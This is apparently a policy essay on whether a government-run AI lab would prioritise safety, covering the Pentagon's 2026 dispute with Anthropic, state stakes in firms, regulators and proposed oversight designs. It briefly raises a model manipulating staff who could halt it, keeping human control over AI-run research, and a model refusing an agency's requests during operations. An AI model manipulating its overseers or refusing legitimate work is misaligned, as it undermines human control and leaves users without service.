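China's government gave Trump no easy way to arrange a joint slowdown. Its foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" and calls to curb AI, though it also criticised "vicious competition" and asked for open and inclusive development. Trump could reasonably doubt that China would match an American pause. But Amodei had asked for international cooperation as well as restraint at home, and a president who badly wanted to slow down would at least have asked what Beijing would accept before refusing.

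### Limits on the government's own use

In June 2026 officials restricted other people's use of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The same month, Trump told the national security agencies in a memorandum to speed up their own use of AI.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is even more direct evidence. Anthropic had limited military use of its models, including bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. One can defend the Pentagon's position on the ground that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. But in this case officials were resisting restraints that a private company wanted.

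In November the Justice Department announced a task force on the misuse of AI. Its founding memorandum is about foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The list doesn't include misuse by American officials. This omission fits the pattern of the rest of the year, but it is weak evidence, because prosecutors mostly deal with crimes by people outside the government and each federal department has an inspector general to watch its staff.

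Governments have sometimes limited themselves. In October 2024 the Biden administration published a list of AI uses that it banned its own national security agencies from pursuing. The next month Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither army was eager to hand over that decision, so both countries gave up little by agreeing. President Nixon gave up more in 1969, when he ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, although his advisers had told him that the weapons' military value was doubtful.

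Officials have been most willing to restrain themselves when the capability was worth little to them. Under the current administration, nearly all restrictions have applied to companies, their customers and foreigners. A government AI lab would have no outside company that could refuse its requests. The lack of such a check matters most for dangers that come from the state's own use of a model, such as an automated weapon that attacks the wrong target or a hacking tool that spreads beyond its victim.

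### What voters want

On the political view, officials will care about safety if voters make them. Aguirre (2025) claims in *Keep the Future Human* that overwhelming majorities of the public want slower and more careful development. He is campaigning against building superhuman AI, so he has a reason to put this strongly, but surveys broadly support his claim. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

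The survey question was a good one because it included a drawback of safety, slower progress, but it left out the possibility of China overtaking the United States. Most respondents also thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. They may well want both safety and a national lead, and a politician can please them by promising both until he has to choose.

How much voters care also matters. Someone can tell a pollster that AI should slow down and then vote based on the price of petrol. The Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026, and Engadget expects them to investigate how technology companies have courted Trump. But voters had many other reasons to choose them, so we can't infer from the result how many wanted slower AI.

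Voters affect both sides of the decision rule. If they would punish a president for an accident, he feels a larger share of the harm. If they would punish him for falling behind China, he values winning more. Falling behind is easier to notice, because newspapers report it whenever a Chinese model tops a ranking. When a president prevents an accident, voters don't see the harm he avoided, and his opponents can still blame him for the delay.

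## Would private ownership keep political goals out of an AI lab?

A state lab would have to serve its officials' goals, but private labs serve politicians too, because they need export licences and government customers, and a hostile president can do them great harm. In the version of Shleifer and Vishny's bargaining model with unrestricted bribes, ownership makes no difference to what the firm does, so the model doesn't imply that private owners would keep politicians out. A fair comparison therefore compares a state lab with private labs as governments actually treat them.

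### Hiring for a friend's election

The economists Marianne Bertrand, Francis Kramarz, Antoinette Schoar and David Thesmar studied whether companies listed on the French stock market did favours for politicians. Many of the chief executives had gone to the same elite schools as leading politicians and had worked for the government before going into business. These executives answered to shareholders and had no official duty to help a mayor keep his seat.

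The four economists used data on individual plants that showed where and when each company added or cut jobs. They compared companies run by connected executives with other listed companies, in election years and other years, and in both closely contested and politically safe areas. According to Desai and Olofsgård's summary in *The Costs of Political Influence* (2011), connected business leaders created more jobs, particularly in contested areas and around elections. Ordinary company growth is an unlikely explanation because it wouldn't follow the electoral calendar. Dinc's study of state banks relies on timing in the same way.

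Bertrand and her colleagues found little sign that the connected companies got subsidies or tax breaks in return. This fits poorly with the bargaining model, in which a politician who doesn't control a firm's hiring has to pay the firm for jobs it doesn't need. The executives may have acted out of friendship, or in the hope of a favour years later, and neither would appear in the accounts.

Desai and Olofsgård found a clearer exchange of benefits between firms and governments in surveys of about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries. Politically influential firms had less trouble with permits and inspectors, paid less in bribes and borrowed more easily. They also employed more workers than they needed and reported more of their sales to the tax office. The surveys didn't show who owned or ran each firm, so the economists couldn't observe political connections directly.

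In their model, an influential firm gives up the right to dismiss workers. Suppose a new machine brings in 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The machine costs 10 a year and its crew costs 50. An ordinary firm can send the crew home in a bad year, so it expects to gain 50 − 10 − 25 = 15 and buys the machine. A firm that can't lay anyone off expects to lose 10 (50 − 10 − 50 = −10) and doesn't buy it. The surveys fit this prediction: influential firms were less likely to open new facilities or product lines, and were less productive.

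These firms remain private, but politicians have taken over some of their control rights. An AI lab has few surplus jobs to offer, so officials are more likely to want a say in how the government may use its models. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over this in 2026.

### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

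In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI made surveillance possible in ways existing law hadn't anticipated. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

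Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats were hard to reconcile, since a company too dangerous to buy from would not also be one the department had to keep as a supplier.

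Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, and signed a formal determination on 3 March.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in a preliminary decision that month and again in her full ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here", and that officials were discussing the use of its Mythos model in sensitive work. People who feared sabotage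 would probably not have done either. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April refused to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September they voted two to one to uphold the designation.

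According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the law in this second case requires only a reasonable judgement that a product is risky, not hostile intent. The judges accepted that a model which refused to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths. They relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had given the same incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court also considered it relevant that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The dissenting judge interpreted this law as requiring hostile intent too.

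The appeals court's worry about reliability is reasonable. Soldiers need to know whether a system will work, and a company can train refusals into a model as well as write them into a contract. But this worry justifies buying a different model, not forbidding contractors to use Claude for unrelated work, as Hegseth's February order did.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported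 by early December 2026, so the second designation still stood.

The Pentagon hadn't changed its position either. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions broader than the two in the court record. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that, after the talks collapsed, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war.

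Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the day before Michael's interview, the company had gone public at a value of almost $2 trillion. It could afford to refuse. A smaller lab that got half its revenue from the Pentagon might well have signed.

The Pentagon's defenders object to the refusal itself. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, but not Amodei. But the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

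Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations worry about the effect on other labs. They told the appeals court that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their brief, which is advocacy. Nobody has measured the effect, but executives at rival labs almost certainly know what happened to Anthropic.

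### The government as a shareholder

The Trump administration has also bought into private companies on a scale unprecedented in the United States. Its biggest stake is 9.9 percent of Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that Tan had agreed to give the government the stake. The $8.9 billion for the shares came from federal support already awarded to Intel but not yet paid.

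The government's stake in Intel gives it profits but no formal control. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. It has been a good investment so far. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint puts its value at $61 billion at its peak and roughly $41 billion after a sell-off. Officials also wanted to support a critical industry and jobs, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

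The US government has no claim on US Steel's profits, but it can veto some of the company's decisions through a golden share it obtained in 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected, according to press reports. This is close to the case in Shleifer and Vishny's model where private shareholders own the firm but a politician controls hiring and can keep workers on at the shareholders' expense.

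Counts of the government's holdings differ. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its figure from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that counts companies. The *Wall Street Journal* counts 43 deals, so a company that made two deals would appear once in Cato's total and twice in the *Journal*'s. Both counts include warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, so warrants don't explain the gap. The US Steel golden share might narrow it, since Cato includes the company but the *Journal* describes its count as covering stock and warrants. The totals also depend on the date, since the government announced four deals in a single week that autumn.

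Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, compares the government to a referee who has bought into some of the teams. The government regulates the companies it has invested in, buys from them and now gains when their shares rise, so it has a reason to favour them over their competitors. He also objects that the administration acquired its stakes without authorisation from Congress, which did authorise the 2008 bank rescue. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who rejects government control of AI altogether, would presumably see these stakes as a step towards it.

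People who see a use for the government's stakes emphasize secure supplies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research group in Washington, says the stakes could make disruptions in the supply of metals, rare earths and chips less likely, but it also warns of cronyism and poor corporate performance. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the government should judge the returns by more than money, but he complains that many people make deals for its portfolio and nobody is in charge of it.

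Security of supply is a plausible reason for the US government to own a stake in Intel, because most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan and private customers won't pay extra for a safer location. It is a weaker reason to own a stake in an AI lab, because the leading labs are already American and a stake wouldn't give the country models it would otherwise lack.

### Proposed stakes in AI companies

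Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that Sam Altman discussed a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI and suggested that the other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a fund that would share AI's gains with the public. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in AI companies.

The proposed 5 percent government stake would be passive and leave the managers in charge. If the proposed 50 percent stake carried votes, and thousands of investors held the rest, the government could in practice choose the board. The company would then be a state-owned firm, and officials could turn it into a government AI lab.

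Even a passive stake would give the government a financial reason to avoid safety delays. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and its shares fall by 10 percent when officials postpone a release. A 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion, which is small next to the federal budget. A 50 percent stake would lose $50 billion, and the officials would have to explain the loss to people expecting dividends. The government would also lose money if an accident ruined the lab, which is a reason for caution, but the loss from a delay is immediate and the accident may never happen.

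Trump has also considered a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI labs need. He told the *New York Post* on 24 November that it was "probably not too late", and the news site Semafor reported a week later that he was seriously weighing it. He hadn't raised it with the company. Nobody has explained how the deal would work, given that Nvidia had no federal grants comparable to Intel's to convert into shares. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

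Trump had already influenced Nvidia without a government stake. Jensen Huang stepped down as its chief executive on 12 November over his relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang has said that he didn't believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset and that he gave her no confidential information about Nvidia. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*, the board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump contacted the company and senior officials assured directors that Huang's return posed no security risk. Trump said Nvidia needed Huang for the United States to keep its lead over China.

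Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, observes that a government stake in Nvidia would not be free-market capitalism, but that the United States abandoned that some time ago. He is right at least that the stake would add little to a president's informal power over the company; its main effects would be dividends and another conflict of interest.

### National champions

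Governments often pick companies to represent the country abroad and help them win. In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (CNA, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*). The companies could get faster export licences, federal financing and help with their foreign operations (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*).

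The Commerce Department has since selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 different firms, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Each group offers foreign buyers a package of chips, models and software. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) had told applicants that American officials would present the packages abroad and might give them priority in government advocacy.

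If the *Journal* was right about the plan, the Commerce Department meant to promote Anthropic to foreign governments while the Pentagon was in court defending its claim that Anthropic was a risk. Commerce's political goal was to make foreign customers depend on American technology, while the Pentagon's was to get models it could use without a supplier's restrictions. A lab under a single ministry would probably face fewer such contradictions, but it would have no friendly department to turn to when its own minister was angry.

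### What officials gained, and whether it affected safety

| Channel | Main example | What officials gained | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | "Any lawful use" clauses | Freedom to use models for any legal military purpose | Weakened limits on misuse and unreliable weapons |
| Threats | Supply-chain-risk designation | A warning to other suppliers, though Anthropic kept its two limits | Probably discouraged safeguards |
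| Stakes | Intel and US Steel | A gain on paper, support for chipmaking, and jobs in Illinois | Little or none |
| Export licences | Nvidia's chip sales to China | A share of the revenue | None intended; the sales helped a rival to train models |
| Export promotion | National champions | Foreign customers for American technology | Not a stated aim |

The Fable 5 restriction doesn't fit this pattern, because officials used export controls to stop a release they thought unsafe. The government can therefore use export controls either to raise money or to prevent misuse. As a large customer, it could also write safety conditions into its contracts, but in the Anthropic dispute it used its buying power to remove conditions.

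The table doesn't prove that officials were indifferent to safety, because buying steel and computer chips has little to do with AI accidents. The contract terms are better evidence of their attitude, because the two limits concerned dangerous uses of a frontier model, and Hegseth called the company's worries understandable.

### What full control would add

Officials can already delay a private lab's release, shut the lab out of government work and pressure its suppliers, but they can't easily make it train a particular model. In a government AI lab, they could order a system for autonomous weapons and have the staff train it from the start not to refuse. They wouldn't need to negotiate terms of use, because the user and the developer would have the same boss.

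State control would also remove the ways the public learned of this dispute. Amodei could publish his reasons for refusing, and his company could sue. As a result, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out months of emails and the threats Hegseth made in a private meeting. The head of a state lab with the same objection could write a memo or resign, but if the work was classified, the public might never hear about either.

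On the other hand, officials who run a lab can't blame a company when something goes wrong. A minister who presses a private lab to drop a safeguard can later say that its engineers were responsible for their own product. If he gave the order inside a state lab, he would take more of the blame, provided anyone found out. State control could therefore make officials feel a larger share of any harm, while also making the harm easier to hide.

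Anthropic's experience suggests what a private lab can refuse. Such a lab can turn down contract terms and keep selling to everyone else. It can decline to sell shares to the government, although Intel's chief executive may not have felt free to do so after the president called for his resignation. It can't ignore an export-control order. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether that law can force a lab to provide a model without its safeguards.

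A refusal by one lab also achieves little if the others accept the government's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic avoided taking part in some uses of AI, but its refusal didn't prevent them. If every leading lab had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model, build its own or use the law to take one. Labs are unlikely to refuse together because they compete for contracts, which go to whichever lab accepts the terms.

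Private labs can use the same freedom to resist officials who want more caution. Under the June 2026 order, showing the government a new model before release was voluntary, so a company in a hurry could refuse.

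## Can a government lab be designed so that safety comes first?

The design of a government AI lab does more for safety if it changes what the people in charge gain and lose, or gives a decision to someone with other priorities. A law that only states that safety comes first does less, because the next minister could ignore it. In the earlier formula for a lab's objective, the more effective designs raise s, the share of an accident's harm that officials feel, or lower the weights on political goods such as prestige and well-timed releases.

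Politicians would have to enact a design that restrains them. They would need a reason to accept it, and the design would then have to survive under successors who may have other goals for the lab.

### A board at arm's length

The government could own and fund the lab but leave decisions about training and release to a board whose members serve long fixed terms. This is corporatization with a safety mandate. Board members who never stand for election gain little from putting jobs in a particular district or releasing a popular model just before an election. A member with a ten-year term is also more likely than a minister to still be in office when something goes wrong.

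Economists have argued about a much larger version of this idea, called market socialism, in which state-owned firms still compete and respond to prices. In the 1930s Oskar Lange wanted the managers of state firms to follow simple rules, such as producing until the cost of one more unit equaled its price. After the planned economies collapsed, Pranab Bardhan and John Roemer proposed that banks supervise publicly owned firms and keep politicians from interfering in them.

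Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *The Politics of Market Socialism*, replied that the debate over market socialism had ignored what politicians want. Dictators don't maximise social welfare, and elected governments have political objectives too. A government has more control rights under socialism than under capitalism, so it can pursue those objectives further. If they are right, a government that sets up an independent board still has the means and the motive to take back control when it wants something from the firm.

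In *On the Workability of Market Socialism*, Bardhan and Roemer (1994) replied that market socialism is conceivable with firms outside state control, and that their critics relied on too narrow a theory of the state. Equinor and Temasek suggest that they had a point, but written promises to leave managers alone have worked less well.

Senegal's government signed such promises with nine state firms in the 1980s. Each "contract-plan" ran for three to five years. The government agreed to let prices rise by set rules, provide money for investment, pay its own overdue bills and stay out of daily decisions, and the managers agreed to cut costs and improve service. *Back to the Future for African Infrastructure* (Nellis, 2006) reports that the government then rejected price rises it had agreed to, and that ministries still didn't pay for their electricity. When managers tried to cut costs as the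 contracts required, their superiors forbade them to dismiss workers or cut off customers who didn't pay. The managers couldn't take the government to court. In Congo, the two sides abandoned 10 of 18 contract-plans early.

Nellis (1988), in *Contract plans and public enterprise performance*, had judged the contracts more favorably, crediting them with clearer goals and better accounts. He thought they worked best in firms that already had decent management, which makes them little help to a government that needs a contract to restrain itself.

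*Enterprise Contracts* (Shirley, 1996) studied 12 state firms with performance contracts in six countries. Productivity trends improved in three firms, stayed the same in six and got worse in three. Governments often broke their promises, and managers, who knew the business better than the officials did, negotiated easy targets. One Korean contract had more than 40 targets. An Indian energy company could meet its output target just by using more inputs. The director of an AI lab could similarly propose safety tests that the next model was sure to pass.

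Contracts with private managers did better, but nine-tenths of the successes were in hotels, agriculture and water, where technology changes slowly or anyone can compare quality. In frontier AI, technology changes quickly and quality is hard to compare. Chile may be the most useful example for a lab. When it privatized its telephone network, it bound later governments with laws that set out how to settle disputes, with a final appeal to an independent Supreme Court. As Shirley points out, governments could give public managers similar protection, but none in her sample did.

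Ministers can also control a board through appointments. In many African state firms, according to Nellis, board seats were rewards for political cronies, retiring generals and members of parliament. A government might accept an arm's-length board because it could then blame the board for an accident. But without changing the law, a later government could fill vacancies with friends or make next year's supply of chips conditional on cooperation.

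### Why central banks have done better

Many governments have kept a similar promise to their central banks, even though low interest rates are popular before an election. New Zealand gave its central bank independence in 1989. Britain's Labour government announced the same change within a week of winning the 1997 election.

Politicians immediately got cheaper borrowing in return. Lenders demand higher interest when they expect a government to let inflation shrink its debts, so a believable promise of low inflation reduces what the government pays. Interest rates on long-term British government debt fell on the day of the announcement. A careful AI lab offers a finance minister no comparable benefit, because lenders don't charge a government less interest for having one.

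A numerical target isn't essential. Germany's central bank was independent from 1957 without a formal inflation target, and the US Federal Reserve adopted one only in 2012. But inflation is easy to see. Shoppers notice it within months, statisticians publish the rate, and savers and lenders who lose money complain. In the 1990s the economist Adam Posen argued that central banks owed their success against inflation largely to support from the financial industry, and that independence alone did little.

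Voters may not punish a government even when its failure is visible. President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. Official inflation passed 80 percent in 2022, and he won re-election the next year.

Catastrophic AI accidents are hopefully too rare to show how safe a lab is. Suppose a careless lab has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.2 percent chance. The careless lab still has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe for five years, compared with 99 percent for the careful lab. If an observer first thought a lab was equally likely to be careful or careless, five years without a catastrophe would raise their estimate that it was careful from 50 percent to only 52 percent. A minister who replaced a careful board with a careless one could therefore probably still cite a clean record at the next election.

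A law could set the board a rule that is easier to check, such as publishing a safety assessment before starting any large training run. Outsiders could then see whether the board followed the rule, though judging the quality of the assessments would be harder. New Zealand's 1989 law also has a provision worth copying. The government could override the central bank's objective, but only through a public order, so voters could see when it did. Each order lasted at most a year before it needed renewing.

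### A separate safety regulator

A regulator gives officials another reason not to ignore safety. Officials who care nothing about an accident may still care about being refused a licence, and this has much the same effect as making them feel a larger share of the harm an accident would cause.

The best-known American example is the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress told it to encourage a private nuclear industry and also to keep that industry safe. By the early 1970s critics thought the commission was neglecting safety. In long public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown if a large pipe burst. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing and inspection to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department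 of Energy.

After the oil embargo of 1973, Presidents Nixon and Ford wanted an agency to develop new sources of energy, so they had reason to support the split, which created one. Reactor builders could also hope that the public would trust an independent regulator. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators.

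The more important fact for a government AI lab is that the split left the plants that made material for nuclear weapons, including Hanford, under the agency that ran them. The new regulator licensed commercial reactors, but that agency continued to oversee the safety of its own plants. Congress didn't create an outside safety board for them until 1988, long after commercial reactors had a separate regulator. The board is also weaker than that regulator, because it can investigate and make recommendations but can't impose fines or close plants. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that restricted the board's access to its sites and staff, and Congress had to strengthen the board's legal rights.

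### Do public bodies obey regulators?

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, give reasons why a public body might obey a regulator less than a company does. A company can often pass compliance costs on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or provide money. The regulator also has less power over a public body. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically threaten to close the US Navy.

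Suppose that obeying a rule costs 10 and the penalty for breaking it is 50. A company with a 30 percent chance of punishment expects to lose 15 by breaking the rule, so it obeys. A public agency might have only a 20 percent chance of punishment, and finding the money to obey might cause it political trouble equivalent to losing another 3. It would then lose 13 by obeying but expect to lose only 10 by breaking the rule, so it breaks the rule.

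The two political scientists tested this with American records on air pollution from more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals between 2000 and 2011, and on drinking water from more than 4,200 utilities between 2010 and 2013. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and 20 percent more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities also broke the rules more often than private ones.

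Regulators were also more lenient with public facilities. According to a summary on an LSE blog, public power plants and hospitals that broke air pollution rules were 20 percent less likely than private violators to pay a fine, but only 1 percent less likely to receive any punitive sanction. Public water utilities were 3 percent less likely to face formal enforcement.

These gaps are modest, and they may exist partly because public bodies often serve difficult places that no company wants. An earlier study of water utilities, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results agree with theirs. Most of the facilities were also local, and a national AI lab would have less trouble finding money for safety than a small town's waterworks, so the compliance problem might be smaller. Enforcement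 would probably be harder, because a federal regulator and a federal lab would work under the same president, and a fine would only move money between government accounts. The regulator would therefore need the power to stop a training run.

A government can also exempt its own projects from the law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Tennessee Valley Authority could not finish the Tellico Dam because it threatened an endangered fish. Congress exempted the dam the next year, and the authority finished it. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had suggested in 1977 that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible", because public agencies have allies who can get them out of trouble.

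A later president could weaken an AI regulator without abolishing it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. A regulator outside the president's control would be harder for a president to weaken. In 1992 Congress allowed states to fine federal facilities that broke hazardous-waste laws, and a president can't dismiss a state's inspectors.

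### Seven safety features inside the project

A government could also build restraint into the lab itself. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should. She proposes seven features, based on interviews with specialists.

| Feature | What the project would set up | Main effect |
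|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, an emergency channel and protected ways to dissent | Leaders hear of dangers sooner |
| Pause protocols | Risk limits, emergency stops and checkpoints | Technical staff can halt work |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to refuse key decisions | Officials lose some control |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Specialised auditors, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe | Leaders get a second opinion |
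| Geopolitics division | Analysts who track rivals and plan for crises | Leaders know more about their lead |
| Verification project | Ways to check compliance with treaties, perhaps through controls built into chips | States can agree to slow down together |
| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI systems may do in the lab's research | People keep control as the work speeds up |

Technical teams would report every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. The company policies Hastings-Woodhouse cites use factors of two, four or six. A hundredfold increase would trigger six reports if the factor were two, but only two reports if it were six. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its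 first year, that channel cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling a designated colleague to stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. The board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that someone could use this power for sabotage. In a weaker version, staff could only request a pause, and auditors would have a short time to decide whether to grant it.

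The board would also have to approve each model at several checkpoints, including before training begins and before the lab uses the model internally. Approval would require a supermajority vote and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't think anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

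Much of this plan addresses the problems that the agency view identifies. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at the contractor that made the boosters couldn't get their objections to the NASA officials who made the final decision. A dissent channel open to contractors, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, might have stopped the launch. But reports and audits don't change what leaders want. The geopolitics division could even add to the pressure if the president starts each day with news of a Chinese breakthrough. It could also show him that the country's lead is bigger than he feared.

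The pause powers and the board address the problem described by the political view, because they let someone other than a politician stop the work. A single national project could also set one standard for pausing, and it would have no American rival to overtake it during a pause. Fear of a foreign rival would remain, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects that fear to tempt the project's leaders to accept some risk of catastrophe.

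Politicians would welcome most of the reporting system, because they want to hear about accidents before the newspapers report them. They would also like her proposal to let the president order an immediate halt. They have less reason to accept a board that can refuse them. She therefore wants Congress to write the board's authority into law, but a president could still nominate members who always vote yes.

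Other features could weaken without any formal change. The lab's leaders could raise a risk limit or ignore a report, and if the lab's work were secret, nobody outside would know. Fear of retaliation already discourages government employees from using the dissent channels at some agencies. The law that protects contractors who report dangers requires a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show for a risk that experts disagree about. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

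### Joint control by several states

If several allied governments had to agree on training and releasing models, benefits to only one of them would count for less. For example, an American president might gain a good deal from releasing a model just before an election, but a Dutch or Japanese minister wouldn't. More politicians would also have to answer to their own voters for an accident. Allied control would do less to reduce the priority given to beating China, because many allies want that too.

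Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies carry out frontier training runs together at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Those who joined would get access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks governments could control that access because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas the controlled goods in the nuclear trade have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

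The voting rule would strongly affect how many runs the lab stopped, both dangerous and safe. Suppose three partners judge each training run independently, and any of them can stop it. If each recognises 60 percent of dangerous runs, together they would stop 94 percent of them. But if each also raised a false alarm about one safe run in ten, they would stop 27 percent of the safe runs. Because of those lost runs, the partner that most wanted to win the race would soon look for a way to leave.

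Britain lost such a veto over the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress who passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 didn't know about it. The Act cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto as part of a new arrangement. Britain had little to bargain with because the United States had the factories and the bombs.

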